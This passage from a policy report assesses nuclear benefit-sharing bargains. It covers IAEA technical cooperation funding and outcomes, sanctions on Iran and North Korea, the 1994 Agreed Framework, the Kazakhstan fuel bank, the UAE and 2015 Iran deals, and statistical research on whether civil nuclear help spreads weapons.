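The United States is by far the largest donor. In 2024 it paid €23.7 million into the fund and another €15.4 million in gifts, together 29 percent of TC's resources. TC has also grown more dependent on the United States for gifts. The American share was nearly a third from 2011 to 2017, according to *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech Ford (2018) gave as a US Assistant Secretary of State, and 45 percent in 2024.

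The United States seems to have kept paying into the TC fund in 2025, because its assigned share is about a quarter of the target and members could hardly have reached 99.6 percent of it without that money. But nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China, which together owe 45 percent of the agency's regular budget, have increasingly paid those dues late. In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the Board it was deeply concerned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and that more than half the members had not yet paid.

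The crisis continued in September. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* about limits on US funding for two non-proliferation agencies whose work the State Department had said advanced US security.

So members paid the voluntary contributions almost in full while falling behind on the compulsory ones. But a full TC fund is of little use if the IAEA cannot pay the people who buy the equipment and arrange the training. Donors can cut gifts faster than any other contribution, and gifts had already fallen in 2025. The EU's members and the European Commission gave TC more than €26 million that year, but they could cover only part of an American withdrawal.

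### What the projects achieved

The IAEA and its donors tend to report outputs, such as machines bought, people trained and countries reached. Only a few projects have good evidence on whether anyone is healthier or better fed as a result.

Zanzibar is the best known of these. Tsetse flies carry parasites that cause a wasting disease in cattle. On Unguja, Zanzibar's main island, the government and its foreign partners first reduced the number of flies with insecticide on cattle and on cloth screens. Then, from 1994 to 1997, aircraft released more than eight million male flies that a laboratory on the mainland had bred and sterilised with radiation. A female tsetse usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Trappers caught the last wild fly in September 1996. Roughly a fifth of the cattle tested before the campaign carried the parasite, but within a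 few years vets found almost none. According to Ford, this ended livestock losses of about $2 million a year.

The evidence is convincing because researchers counted flies and parasites before and after, and the flies have not returned. It also helped that Unguja is an island. On the African mainland, flies can return from neighbouring areas, so success on Unguja does not mean the method will work across the continent.

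Other results are harder to credit to the IAEA:

| Project | What TC helped provide | Effect reported | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetse fly, Zanzibar | Sterile flies, training | No wild flies since 1996; cattle disease almost gone | Hard to repeat away from an island |
| Fruit fly, Croatia | Sterile flies | Damage to mandarins down 96 percent | Weather and other pest control also matter |
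| Rinderpest, a cattle plague, in Africa | Diagnostic tests | Disease eradicated | Vaccination by others did most of the work |
| Rice, Bangladesh | New varieties bred with radiation | Output tripled over several decades | Irrigation, fertiliser and other new varieties |
| Internal radiotherapy, Honduras | First public service | About 1,000 patients a year expected | Nothing on survival |

The effects in the table, apart from the Zanzibar fly counts, come mostly from Ford's speech, which drew on the IAEA's records. He was there to praise the programme and gave dozens of examples, none of them failures. Such lists don't separate the IAEA's contribution from other causes, as the Bangladeshi rice example shows. Breeders expose seeds to radiation, which causes random mutations, and then select the plants that do well. Some of the resulting varieties are very good, but Bangladeshi farmers were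 also irrigating more land, using more fertiliser and planting plenty of improved rice bred in the ordinary way. Measuring the IAEA's part in the increase would require comparing farmers who planted the new varieties with similar farmers who did not.

Rays of Hope, which began in 2022, is the IAEA's best answer to the criticism that TC spreads its money too thinly, because it concentrates on countries with little or no radiotherapy. By September 2025, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025), it had led to action in 40 countries, including new hospitals, radiotherapy machines and trained physicists. It also has 18 "anchor centres", which are established hospitals that train staff from other countries.

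Those are still outputs, and a machine cures nobody if patients arrive too late or if it breaks down and nobody can repair it. An inventory taken in 2015 would have counted Uganda as a country with radiotherapy, but its only machine broke down for good in 2016, and patients had to travel abroad or go without until a replacement, bought with the IAEA's help, opened in January 2018. Better measures would be how many patients finish their treatment and how many are alive five years later, compared with before the machine came. Even without those figures, there is a strong case that the IAEA's help benefits countries that had no radiotherapy, because the treatment is known to work and their governments had not managed to buy it on the open market.

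Atoms4Food, which the IAEA started with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization in 2023, is newer and its results are less clear. It brings together older techniques, including sterile insect release, radiation breeding of crops, and isotope studies of soil and water. These techniques have a track record, but it is too early to say whether combining them in one programme has improved anyone's diet.

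In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found it unclear how far TC was meeting countries' development needs, partly because the IAEA had not updated its performance measures since 2002. The central criterion quoted in the IAEA's quality guidance also dates from 2002. GAO noted that the IAEA had no policy on when a country becomes rich enough to stop receiving help. Singapore, Qatar and Saudi Arabia still received small amounts in 2024.

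The IAEA documents its spending better than its results. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, its external auditor, gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion, which the EU welcomed. Such an opinion confirms that the accounts fairly show where the money went, but it does not cover whether the projects were worthwhile. In June 2026 the EU was still encouraging the agency to use "verifiable and transparent indicators" for the results of TC projects. Donors have been asking for much the same thing since before GAO's report.

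### What a state loses by misbehaving

By the logic of the bargain, states that break the rules or stay outside the NPT ought to get less TC. The amounts for 2024 show little sign of this:

| State | Standing | TC in 2024, with its estimated share of regional projects |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Outside the NPT, nuclear-armed | €1,675,000 |
| Iran | NPT member; Board found it in breach of safeguards in 2005 and 2025 | €647,000 |
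| Syria | NPT member; Board found it in breach in 2011 | €607,000 |
| Israel | Outside the NPT, nuclear-armed | €308,000 |
| India | Outside the NPT, nuclear-armed | €68,000 |

The average recipient got about €770,000. Pakistan got more than twice that and was the second-largest recipient in Asia and the Pacific, after Jordan. Iran paid nothing into the fund and received more than Uganda, which has no such record. TC is open to every IAEA member, whether or not it has joined the NPT. GAO found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism, together received more than $55 million in TC assistance between 1997 and 2007.

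Recipient states, through the G-77 and China, hold that attaching "any form of conditionality" to TC would be inconsistent with the IAEA's Statute. They have a point about ordinary projects, since nothing in the Statute restricts help to states that suppliers like. But the Board can cut off help to a state that breaks its safeguards agreement, so TC has never been entirely unconditional. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, argues that the larger weakness is the lack of any penalty fixed in advance. Each case becomes a political argument, which a government can prolong while its programme continues.

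The Board has rarely used this power. In June 1994 it suspended all non-medical TC to North Korea, which was blocking inspectors from finding out how much plutonium it had made. Three days later North Korea announced it was leaving the IAEA. The TC accounts still list it as a former member that owes $39,712 in old project charges.

Iran is the best test. In November 2006 the IAEA Board declined to help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium. The next month the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over Iran's enrichment programme and limited technical cooperation in Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, with an exception for light-water reactors. IAEA staff reviewed the 55 projects that involved Iran, and in March 2007 the Board agreed to stop or restrict 22 of them.

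Iran's ambassador replied that none of the projects were related to enrichment, which would continue. Iran kept enriching uranium and increased the number of centrifuges installed at its Natanz plant from about 1,300 in April 2007 to nearly 3,000 by November.

The cuts coincided with other sanctions, so we cannot isolate their effect. But if the whole package failed to slow Iran, the TC cuts can hardly have done so by themselves. Iran was spending very large sums on a programme its leaders considered a matter of national independence, and the Board took away only some training courses and equipment. In the earlier model, TC adds almost nothing to *L*, the loss a cheating state risks, for a government that badly wants a bomb.

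Cutting more projects would not have helped much. The 33 that remained were largely the ones that helped ordinary Iranians. Humane benefits like these are harder to threaten to remove, because few governments want to withhold cancer treatment to punish a country for its centrifuge programme.

Even the precedent proved weak when Syria asked in November 2008 for help with a study for a nuclear power station. Israel had bombed a building in Syria a year earlier, and the IAEA was investigating whether it had been a secret reactor. The United States, Canada and Australia objected to the project. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that nobody had yet proved the accusation, and the Board approved the project with a promise of close monitoring.

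The restrictions on Iran ended in January 2016 under the nuclear deal of the previous year. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the old UN resolutions, though Iran, Russia and China do not accept that they apply. The Board had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, and an IAEA (2026) resolution repeats this. The finding allows TC to be suspended, but given the experience of 2007, suspension is unlikely to change Iranian policy.

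TC may have a more modest benefit, which is goodwill toward the IAEA. Well over a hundred governments get a visible return from an agency best known for inspecting them, and many of them sit on the Board that votes on safeguards. Officials who have worked with the IAEA on a hospital may also find it easier to deal with its inspectors. This benefit is plausible and would explain why suppliers keep paying for a programme with so little power to punish, but it is almost impossible to measure.

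### Screening for dangerous projects

The amounts are small, but a project in the wrong field could still help someone build a bomb. After 1977 the IAEA ruled out help with the most sensitive technologies, chiefly enrichment and reprocessing. The agency still screens proposals under rules its Board adopted in 1979 (INFCIRC/267), and a government must also promise to use what it receives only for peaceful purposes.

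The IAEA's safeguards department knew which countries worried inspectors, but before 2005 its review of technical cooperation proposals was weak and had little influence. The agency's current procedures provide for staff to identify and address safeguards issues in every proposal.

Outsiders found the projects even harder to judge. GAO looked at how the US Department of Energy and its laboratories had reviewed 1,565 proposed projects between 1998 and 2006. The reviewers had more than a title for only 3 percent of them. A title such as "Human resource development in nuclear technology" could cover a course for hospital physicists or one for reactor engineers. The reviewers still identified 43 projects as carrying some risk, and the IAEA approved 34 of them. GAO could not establish whether the State Department had done anything about the concerns. The 79 percent approval rate may be less worrying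 than it looks, because the reviewers were mostly guessing from titles and some of the 43 projects may have been harmless.

The low count of 43 risky projects out of 1,565 is no more reassuring. The reviewers knew almost nothing about the other 1,522, so some of those may have been risky too.

A uranium exploration project could help a weapons programme even if it complies with the rules. Prospecting is not one of the sensitive technologies, and the IAEA's full inspection procedures begin only once a plant has purified the uranium enough for making fuel or for enrichment. American critics of TC allege that it helped Pakistan and North Korea find and develop uranium deposits, and so contributed to their weapons programmes. This allegation fits the broader argument by the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that TC has made weapons programmes more likely.

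But domestic uranium ore is unusually valuable to a country with a secret or uninspected nuclear programme. Pakistan could not import uranium for weapons because the main suppliers sold it only under safeguards, which did not apply to uranium Pakistan mined itself.

How much the projects contributed is much less clear. The critics rely mainly on what the projects were about, rather than on evidence tracing ore from a TC site to a bomb. A TC project of the usual size would have paid for instruments, some laboratory work and visits by a few geologists, far less than a working mine requires. Both countries had their own geologists and strong reasons to look for uranium, so they would very probably have found it without the IAEA, though the help may have saved them some time.

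Training is even harder to screen, because an engineer who learns to handle radioactive material safely can use the skill in a hospital or a reprocessing plant, and the IAEA cannot follow every former trainee's career. Stricter screening would need more detail about proposals and closer checks on the people involved. In June 2026 the G-77 and China told the Board that the existing rules in INFCIRC/267 were "sufficient and effective".

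## Reactors and fuel offered directly for restraint, from 1994

The IAEA provides technical cooperation to almost any member that asks, so this aid is a poor test of whether a government will make a specific concession for a specific benefit. A few agreements since 1994 were much closer to direct trades. Under the first, North Korea would receive oil and two power reactors if it stopped making plutonium.

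### The terms of the Agreed Framework

By 1994 North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a partly finished plant for extracting plutonium, and two much larger reactors under construction. IAEA inspectors had found that North Korea's account of its past plutonium production was inconsistent. In March 1993 the country announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but negotiated instead. Kang Sok Ju and Robert Gallucci, the two countries' chief negotiators, signed the *Agreed Framework* (1994) in Geneva on 21 October.

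North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003, and heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running. Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but operators have to shut them down to remove the fuel, and inspectors can easily detect a shutdown. North Korea also could not make the reactors' fuel itself, and Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, counts that dependence on foreign suppliers as an extra benefit for the United States.

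The two sides did not trust each other, so they split the exchange into steps:

1. North Korea would freeze its plants within a month, and the oil would start within three.
2. The suppliers would build much of the first reactor, but none of its key nuclear parts.
3. North Korea would satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium.
4. The nuclear parts would arrive, and North Korea's used fuel would start to leave the country.
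5. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants when the second reactor was complete.

They never got past the second step.

### What each side delivered

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes five plutonium facilities | November 1994 | Done on time; lasted until December 2002 |
| Heavy fuel oil | 150,000 tonnes in the first year, then 500,000 a year | Nearly all of it, often months late, until late 2002 |
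| Contract to supply the reactors | April 1995 | December 1995 |
| Lower trade barriers | January 1995 | Main American easing in June 2000 |
| Two reactors | 2003 | First concrete in August 2002; never finished |
| North Korea accounts for its past plutonium | Before the key nuclear parts arrive | Never |

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to supply the oil and the reactors. The European Union joined its board in 1997. KEDO had delivered 3.10 million tonnes of oil by the end of 2001, according to its *Annual Report* (2002). The schedule required 3.15 million by that October, so North Korea got almost all the oil it was owed, but late. KEDO put flow meters on North Korean power stations to check that they were burning the oil for heat and electricity.

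A shortage of money caused the delays. Republicans, who mostly disliked the deal, won both houses of Congress less than three weeks after Gallucci signed it. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress to expect to pay $20–30 million a year. By 1998, KEDO was $47 million in debt, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*. American payments reached $90.5 million in 2002 and totaled $403.7 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

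The reactors were far more expensive, and South Korea offered to pay 70 percent of an estimated $4.6 billion. North Korea did not want reactors from its rival and insisted on calling them American, while South Korea wanted to call them Korean. The two sides settled on a technical description that named neither country. KEDO did not sign the main construction contract until December 1999, more than five years after the Agreed Framework. Its contractor, the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), had to level a 60-metre hill and build a harbour, roads and housing. When North Korea withdrew half its workers over pay, KEPCO brought in about 430 from Uzbekistan.

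Even without a political crisis, the reactors would not have supplied electricity for years. North Korea's grid could not have carried the output of even one of them, and none of KEDO's members wanted to pay the billion dollars or more needed to upgrade it. Nobody had settled who would pay for an accident. The United States also needed a nuclear cooperation agreement with North Korea before suppliers could ship the main components, and Congress would have been hard to persuade. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* puts the earliest realistic date for the first reactor at 2008.

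### What the freeze prevented

The freeze itself worked. According to GAO's *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), inspectors were monitoring all five facilities about a month after the signing. North Korea made no new plutonium at them for eight years.

Estimates of how many bombs this prevented vary a lot. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, thought that without the deal North Korea could have had as many as 100 bombs by 2003. History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* cites an American intelligence figure of 30 bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Both figures assume that North Korea would have finished its two large reactors, which is far from certain because the country went through a famine in the 1990s.

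A more cautious estimate excludes those two. The small reactor could make up to about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 48 kilograms over the eight years, and its used fuel already contained another 25 to 30. The total is about nine of the IAEA's significant quantities. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, and enough for about 45 in 2020.

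The large reactors mattered most. They had a planned capacity of 250 megawatts, compared with 5 for the working reactor, and after eight years of neglect they were beyond repair. Christopher Lawrence of Georgetown University calculates in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) that North Korea in effect gave up more than 98 percent of the plutonium capacity it had been building.

### The hidden enrichment programme and the collapse

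During the freeze North Korea was also acquiring centrifuge technology, with help from the Pakistani network that supplied Iran. The inspectors at Yongbyon monitored the plutonium plants and had no right to search the rest of the country. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was pursuing a uranium enrichment programme. American diplomats confronted North Korean officials that October and reported that the officials had admitted it. North Korea denied having done so, but later acknowledged the programme.

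It is debatable whether this broke the Agreed Framework. The Nautilus Institute's *The Agreed Framework Is Dead, Long Live the Agreed Framework* points out that the freeze applied only to the plutonium plants and that the text does not mention enrichment. But North Korea had also promised to "consistently take steps" to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants, and a secret programme to build one is hard to reconcile with that promise.

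The programme was still at an early stage. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, North Korea in October 2002 had no nuclear weapons, at most a few kilograms of separated plutonium and probably no highly enriched uranium. But John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the deal.

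KEDO's board decided in November 2002 to stop the oil shipments. Within weeks North Korea announced it would restart Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared it was leaving the NPT. It then extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003, and its last workers left in January 2006. North Korea tested its first bomb nine months later.

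### Rival explanations

One explanation is that North Korea always meant to build a bomb. Gallucci (2025) describes this view in *Fallout*, a review of a book by his former colleague Joel Wit. In this view, Kim Il Sung saw nuclear weapons as essential to his country's survival by the 1980s, and his government negotiated to get as much as it could for a promise it did not intend to keep. Gallucci offers this as one way of looking at the history, but it carries some weight because he negotiated the deal.

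The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Dilemma* adds that North Korea was never going to let inspectors find out what had happened to its old plutonium, and that those inspections should have begun by May 2002. That date depended on the reactors being on schedule, but KEDO had not yet poured the first foundation by then. The Agreed Framework did not require full inspection until a "significant portion" of the project was complete. North Korea may well have intended to refuse the inspections, but it was not yet required to accept them.

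Others put more of the blame on Washington. The oil was late, the reactors were years behind schedule, and the promised normalization of relations mostly never happened. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), written by someone who left the site on the last boat, argues that KEDO did not fail and that the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff". In this account, a nearly finished reactor would have forced Kim Jong Il to choose between electricity and weapons, though the article concedes that nobody can know which he would have chosen.

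Lawrence thinks both camps misunderstand what the reactors were for. He argues that North Korea wanted them because they would tie the United States to it for decades. If it had only wanted electricity, coal-fired power stations would have been faster, cheaper and easier to connect. Gallucci told him that the North Koreans wanted the Americans "hardwired in". On this view, the centrifuges were insurance against the Americans backing out. The mistake was to let South Korea and Japan pay for nearly everything, because that left Washington with little to lose by walking away. Not all the negotiators agree. Gary Samore recalled that when the Americans asked why it had to be reactors, the answer amounted to "Kim Il-sung said so".

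North Korea's centrifuge purchases can't settle the argument, because a government planning to cheat and a government hedging would both have made them. The test was to keep building the reactors and see whether North Korea would give up its uranium programme to get the nuclear parts, but the events of 2002 ended it. North Korea probably would not have admitted inspectors everywhere. Stopping the oil was still a bad trade, because it gave up a working freeze on plutonium in response to a uranium programme that was years from producing a bomb. Once the oil stopped, North Korea had almost nothing left to lose in terms of the compliance condition set out earlier.

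### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran publicly justified the plant by saying that foreigners might cut off its fuel, which was not absurd given how suppliers had behaved in the 1970s. The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to remove that excuse. Unlike the bank Eisenhower proposed in 1953, it holds only low-enriched uranium and doesn't require the nuclear powers to give up any bomb material.

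In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million for a bank of low-enriched uranium, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, if governments gave another $100 million. The United States gave about half of that, and the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway gave most of the rest. Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to host the bank at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. The bank's 90 tonnes would fill one large reactor or refuel it three times, according to the IAEA's *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

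A government that wants to draw on the bank must show that its supply has failed in exceptional circumstances and that it can't buy elsewhere. It must have a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material, have no open question about its compliance before the IAEA's Board, and pay the market price in advance. The bank therefore serves as insurance rather than aid. It is small partly because the IAEA says it must not distort the commercial market.

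These conditions exclude many of the governments with most reason to worry about losing their fuel supply. Iran would not have qualified at any time since 2003, except perhaps for a few years after 2016, and India and Pakistan do not qualify. The bank would be more useful to a country that met the conditions but fell out with its supplier over an unrelated matter. Even that country would still need a company to turn the bank's uranium, which is stored as a chemical compound, into fuel assemblies made for its reactor's design, and sometimes only one or two companies make them.

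Many developing countries disliked the idea of a fuel bank from the start. Some earlier American and European proposals would have guaranteed fuel only to countries that did not enrich uranium themselves, and governments such as Brazil, Argentina and South Africa suspected that a voluntary bank would be used to argue that they should give up a right they thought the NPT protected. When the IAEA Board approved the bank in December 2010, nobody voted against it, but six countries abstained, including those three. The IAEA now stresses that the bank does not affect members' right to develop their own fuel production. Preserving that right made the bank acceptable, but it also means that the IAEA gets no promise of restraint in return.

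No country has ever asked for the bank's uranium, according to the host plant's account in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may still be worth having as insurance, but it could not have helped when the market was severely tested after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several European utilities wanted to stop buying Russian fuel and turned to Westinghouse and other commercial suppliers, and the difficulty was in making the fuel assemblies. It is hard to name a country that has decided against enrichment because the bank exists.

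### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing. It announced the policy in 2008, put it into national law in 2009, and then accepted it as a binding condition of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which took effect on 17 December 2009. Ten days later the UAE ordered four large reactors for about $20 billion from a consortium led by KEPCO. The same company had been building reactors in North Korea. The first UAE reactor began supplying electricity in August 2020, and the fourth entered commercial service in 2024. Together the four produce about a quarter of the country's power.

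American supporters called this the "gold standard" and wanted to require it of everyone. But the UAE paid a South Korean builder the commercial price for its reactors. From the United States, it mainly got approval, which it needed because the reactors contain American technology, and a good reputation with a government that also protects it militarily. By the definition at the start of this report, the deal involved very little benefit sharing.

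Other buyers have not followed. Ford (2019), in *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, said that only two American partners had accepted a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing. One already had a law against both, and the other had no alternative supplier. He did not name them, but they are evidently the UAE and Taiwan. Varnum (2012), in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, concluded from interviews in Ankara and Istanbul that Turkey would have refused such a condition, although it had no near-term plans to enrich. Turkey did tighten its export controls while it waited for its own American agreement, so a milder demand probably achieved more than the gold standard would have.

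The UAE can also ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another country in the region better terms. That clause matters because Saudi Arabia wants American reactors but has resisted making the same promise.

### Iran and the agreement of 2015

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges when it reached an agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It could keep enriching uranium, but it agreed to remove about two-thirds of the machines, to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent for fifteen years, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, it mainly got relief from sanctions, which came in January 2016. Its oil exports roughly doubled within about a year.

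Civil nuclear cooperation was a smaller part of the offer, set out in an annex that was long on possibilities and short on dates:

| Project | Main partners | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium in exchange for Iran's enriched stock | Russia, Kazakhstan | Delivered around the start of 2016 |
| Redesign of the Arak reactor to make much less plutonium | China, with the United States and later Britain | Design work; the reactor never started |
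| Conversion of part of the Fordow enrichment plant to make isotopes for medicine and industry | Russia | Early work, which Russia suspended in December 2019 |
| Nuclear safety | European Union | Studies and training, but no safety centre |
| New power reactors | Any willing supplier | None beyond those Russia had contracted to build in 2014 |

Iran did its part at Arak before anyone had built the replacement reactor. In January 2016, it removed the existing reactor's core and filled the openings with concrete.

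President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States at first issued waivers that let foreign companies continue the nuclear projects, but it ended most of them in 2019 and 2020. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then broke them in stages from July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at that level, or roughly ten significant quantities.

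Little of the 2015 bargain is left in late 2026. The revived UN sanctions make it almost impossible for most suppliers to resume the projects, though Russia signed a $25 billion agreement in September 2025 for four more reactors in Iran. Iran's enriched uranium is a separate subject of negotiation. Kazakhstan was willing in May 2026 to store it if the United States and Iran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

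### Speed, reversibility and motive

| | North Korea, 1994 | UAE, 2009 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of delivery | Oil in 3 months; reactors due in 9 years, never finished | First reactor in 11 years | Sanctions relief in 6 months; most nuclear projects unfinished |
| What suppliers could stop | Oil and reactor parts | Fuel, parts and services | Sanctions relief and nuclear projects |
| What the recipient could undo | The freeze on its small reactor | The law, though it has no enrichment plant | The limits on its centrifuges |
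| Security motive for a bomb | Very strong | Weak | Strong |
| How long the restraint lasted | 8 years, for plutonium only | Since 2009 | About three and a half years |

The UAE has the best record, but it is the weakest evidence that these deals work, because it had American protection and no weapons programme to give up. North Korea and Iran are much harder tests. Both held back on the activities that inspectors were monitoring while the main benefits kept coming, and Iran continued to do so for a year after they stopped. That is a better record than critics of these deals usually acknowledge. But both governments kept the ability to resume those activities, and North Korea was working on a second route to the bomb throughout.

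Reactors are awkward to promise because they take so long to build. The delay helps the supplier in theory, since it has something to withhold for a decade, but the United States holds two or three presidential elections in that time. The Agreed Framework and the Iran agreement both lost American support after a new president took office. Oil and sanctions relief arrive much sooner, but a new president can stop them just as quickly.

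Most of the restraint that outlasted the agreements was physical. North Korea restarted its small reactor within months but never recovered its two large ones, and Iran put its centrifuges back but never ran its reactor at Arak. A supplier that expects its successors to break the deal has good reason to pay for demolition early.

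## Does peaceful nuclear help spread weapons? Research since 2009

In 2009 political scientists began publishing statistical tests of whether peaceful nuclear help makes a bomb more likely, using records of nearly every country since the Second World War. Individual cases, such as India's bomb or the many recipients that never tried to build one, can't show the average effect.

Each record covers one country in one year, or a "country-year". The row for Brazil in 1975, for instance, gives the nuclear help Brazil had received by then, its wealth, its rivals and allies, and whether it started a weapons programme that year. A country that never starts one adds another "no" every year, so the datasets are large but contain very few starts. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) used 6,198 country-years from 1954 to 2000, and its percentages imply that only about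 15 of them were starts.

### Cooperation agreements of every kind

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely than others to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

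In the dissertation behind the article, Fuhrmann attributes the link to the nuclear bureaucracy and trained scientists that civil help leaves behind. They make a bomb cheaper to build, so a government may decide to build one in response to a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing. In the earlier model, peaceful help raises *S* long before anyone thinks of cheating, and a new enemy then raises *V*.

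One weakness of the data is that a signed agreement may never lead to anything. Miller lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons at some point. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann found that agreements on nuclear power were associated with a higher chance of a weapons programme, but these five countries had no power programme that could have caused their weapons programmes. They may have learned something useful from other cooperation under the agreements, or may have signed because they were already interested in a bomb.

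Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to the article a year later in *Correspondence* (2010), an exchange with Fuhrmann in the same journal. Kroenig had by then published his own study of a much narrower kind of help.

### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted only "sensitive" help, which he defined as large amounts of weapon-grade material, help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and help designing or building the bomb itself. He excluded reactors, scientific exchanges and uranium prospecting. He included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it, and found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000.

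He then used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb acquires it at a given time. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivals, allies and type of government, sensitive help multiplied that chance by about eight. But the estimate is very imprecise, because only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. His standard error implies a 95 percent range from a little over 2 to about 28 times.

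The case histories support the result more convincingly than the statistics do. By Kroenig's account, France built Dimona for Israel, gave it a bomb design and let Israelis observe French tests, and Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq, which had far less help, spent billions of dollars and failed with centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods before settling on separating uranium with magnets.

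The trouble is that much of this help was never peaceful. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it wanted China to be able to deter an American attack, and nobody needs a bomb design to generate electricity. Kroenig's 12 recipients fall into three groups:

| Recipients | Sensitive help | Did they get the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Israel, Pakistan | Reprocessing for all three, enrichment for China and Pakistan, bomb designs for Israel and Pakistan | Yes, all by 1990 |
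| Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Algeria | Reprocessing, and for Brazil enrichment too | No |
| Iran, Libya, North Korea | Enrichment and reprocessing, mainly from Pakistan, and a bomb design for Libya | Only North Korea, in 2006 |

Most of the countries that built bombs had suppliers that wanted to arm them or did not mind doing so. The six countries in the middle row all described their programmes as civil, and none has built a bomb. This is only partly reassuring, because Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and the United States put heavy pressure on Taiwan. North Korea's first bomb is weak evidence about the effect of Pakistani help, since the plutonium came from North Korea's own reactor.

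Some of the coding choices also matter a lot. India counts as a country that got the bomb without sensitive help, because CIRUS was a research reactor. Egypt counts as a recipient from 1980 because France helped it with reprocessing, although Kroenig elsewhere uses Egypt as his example of a country that failed to find a serious supplier. Because the variable is yes-or-no, Egypt's modest help counts as much as the help Israel received at Dimona.

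### IAEA projects on the fuel cycle

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) tested whether a much smaller form of aid, the IAEA's technical cooperation (TC) projects, made governments more likely to start weapons programmes between 1972 and 2000. Their main models use 4,241 country-years, and they separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle from all the others.

They used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It models the odds that a country starts a weapons programme, meaning the chance that it does divided by the chance that it does not. In their fullest model, the coefficient on fuel-cycle projects is 0.504. Logit coefficients are logarithms, so each extra project multiplies the odds by *e*^0.504, or about 1.66.

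The effect compounds. A country that goes from 0.7 projects to 4.1 has 3.4 more, which multiplies the odds by *e*^(0.504 × 3.4), or about 5.5. When an event is this rare, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so the yearly probability should also rise about five and a half times. Brown and Kaplow's predicted probabilities do so, allowing for rounding:

| Fuel-cycle projects | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Chance over ten years, if nothing else changes |
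|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 4.1 | 0.75% | 7.3% |

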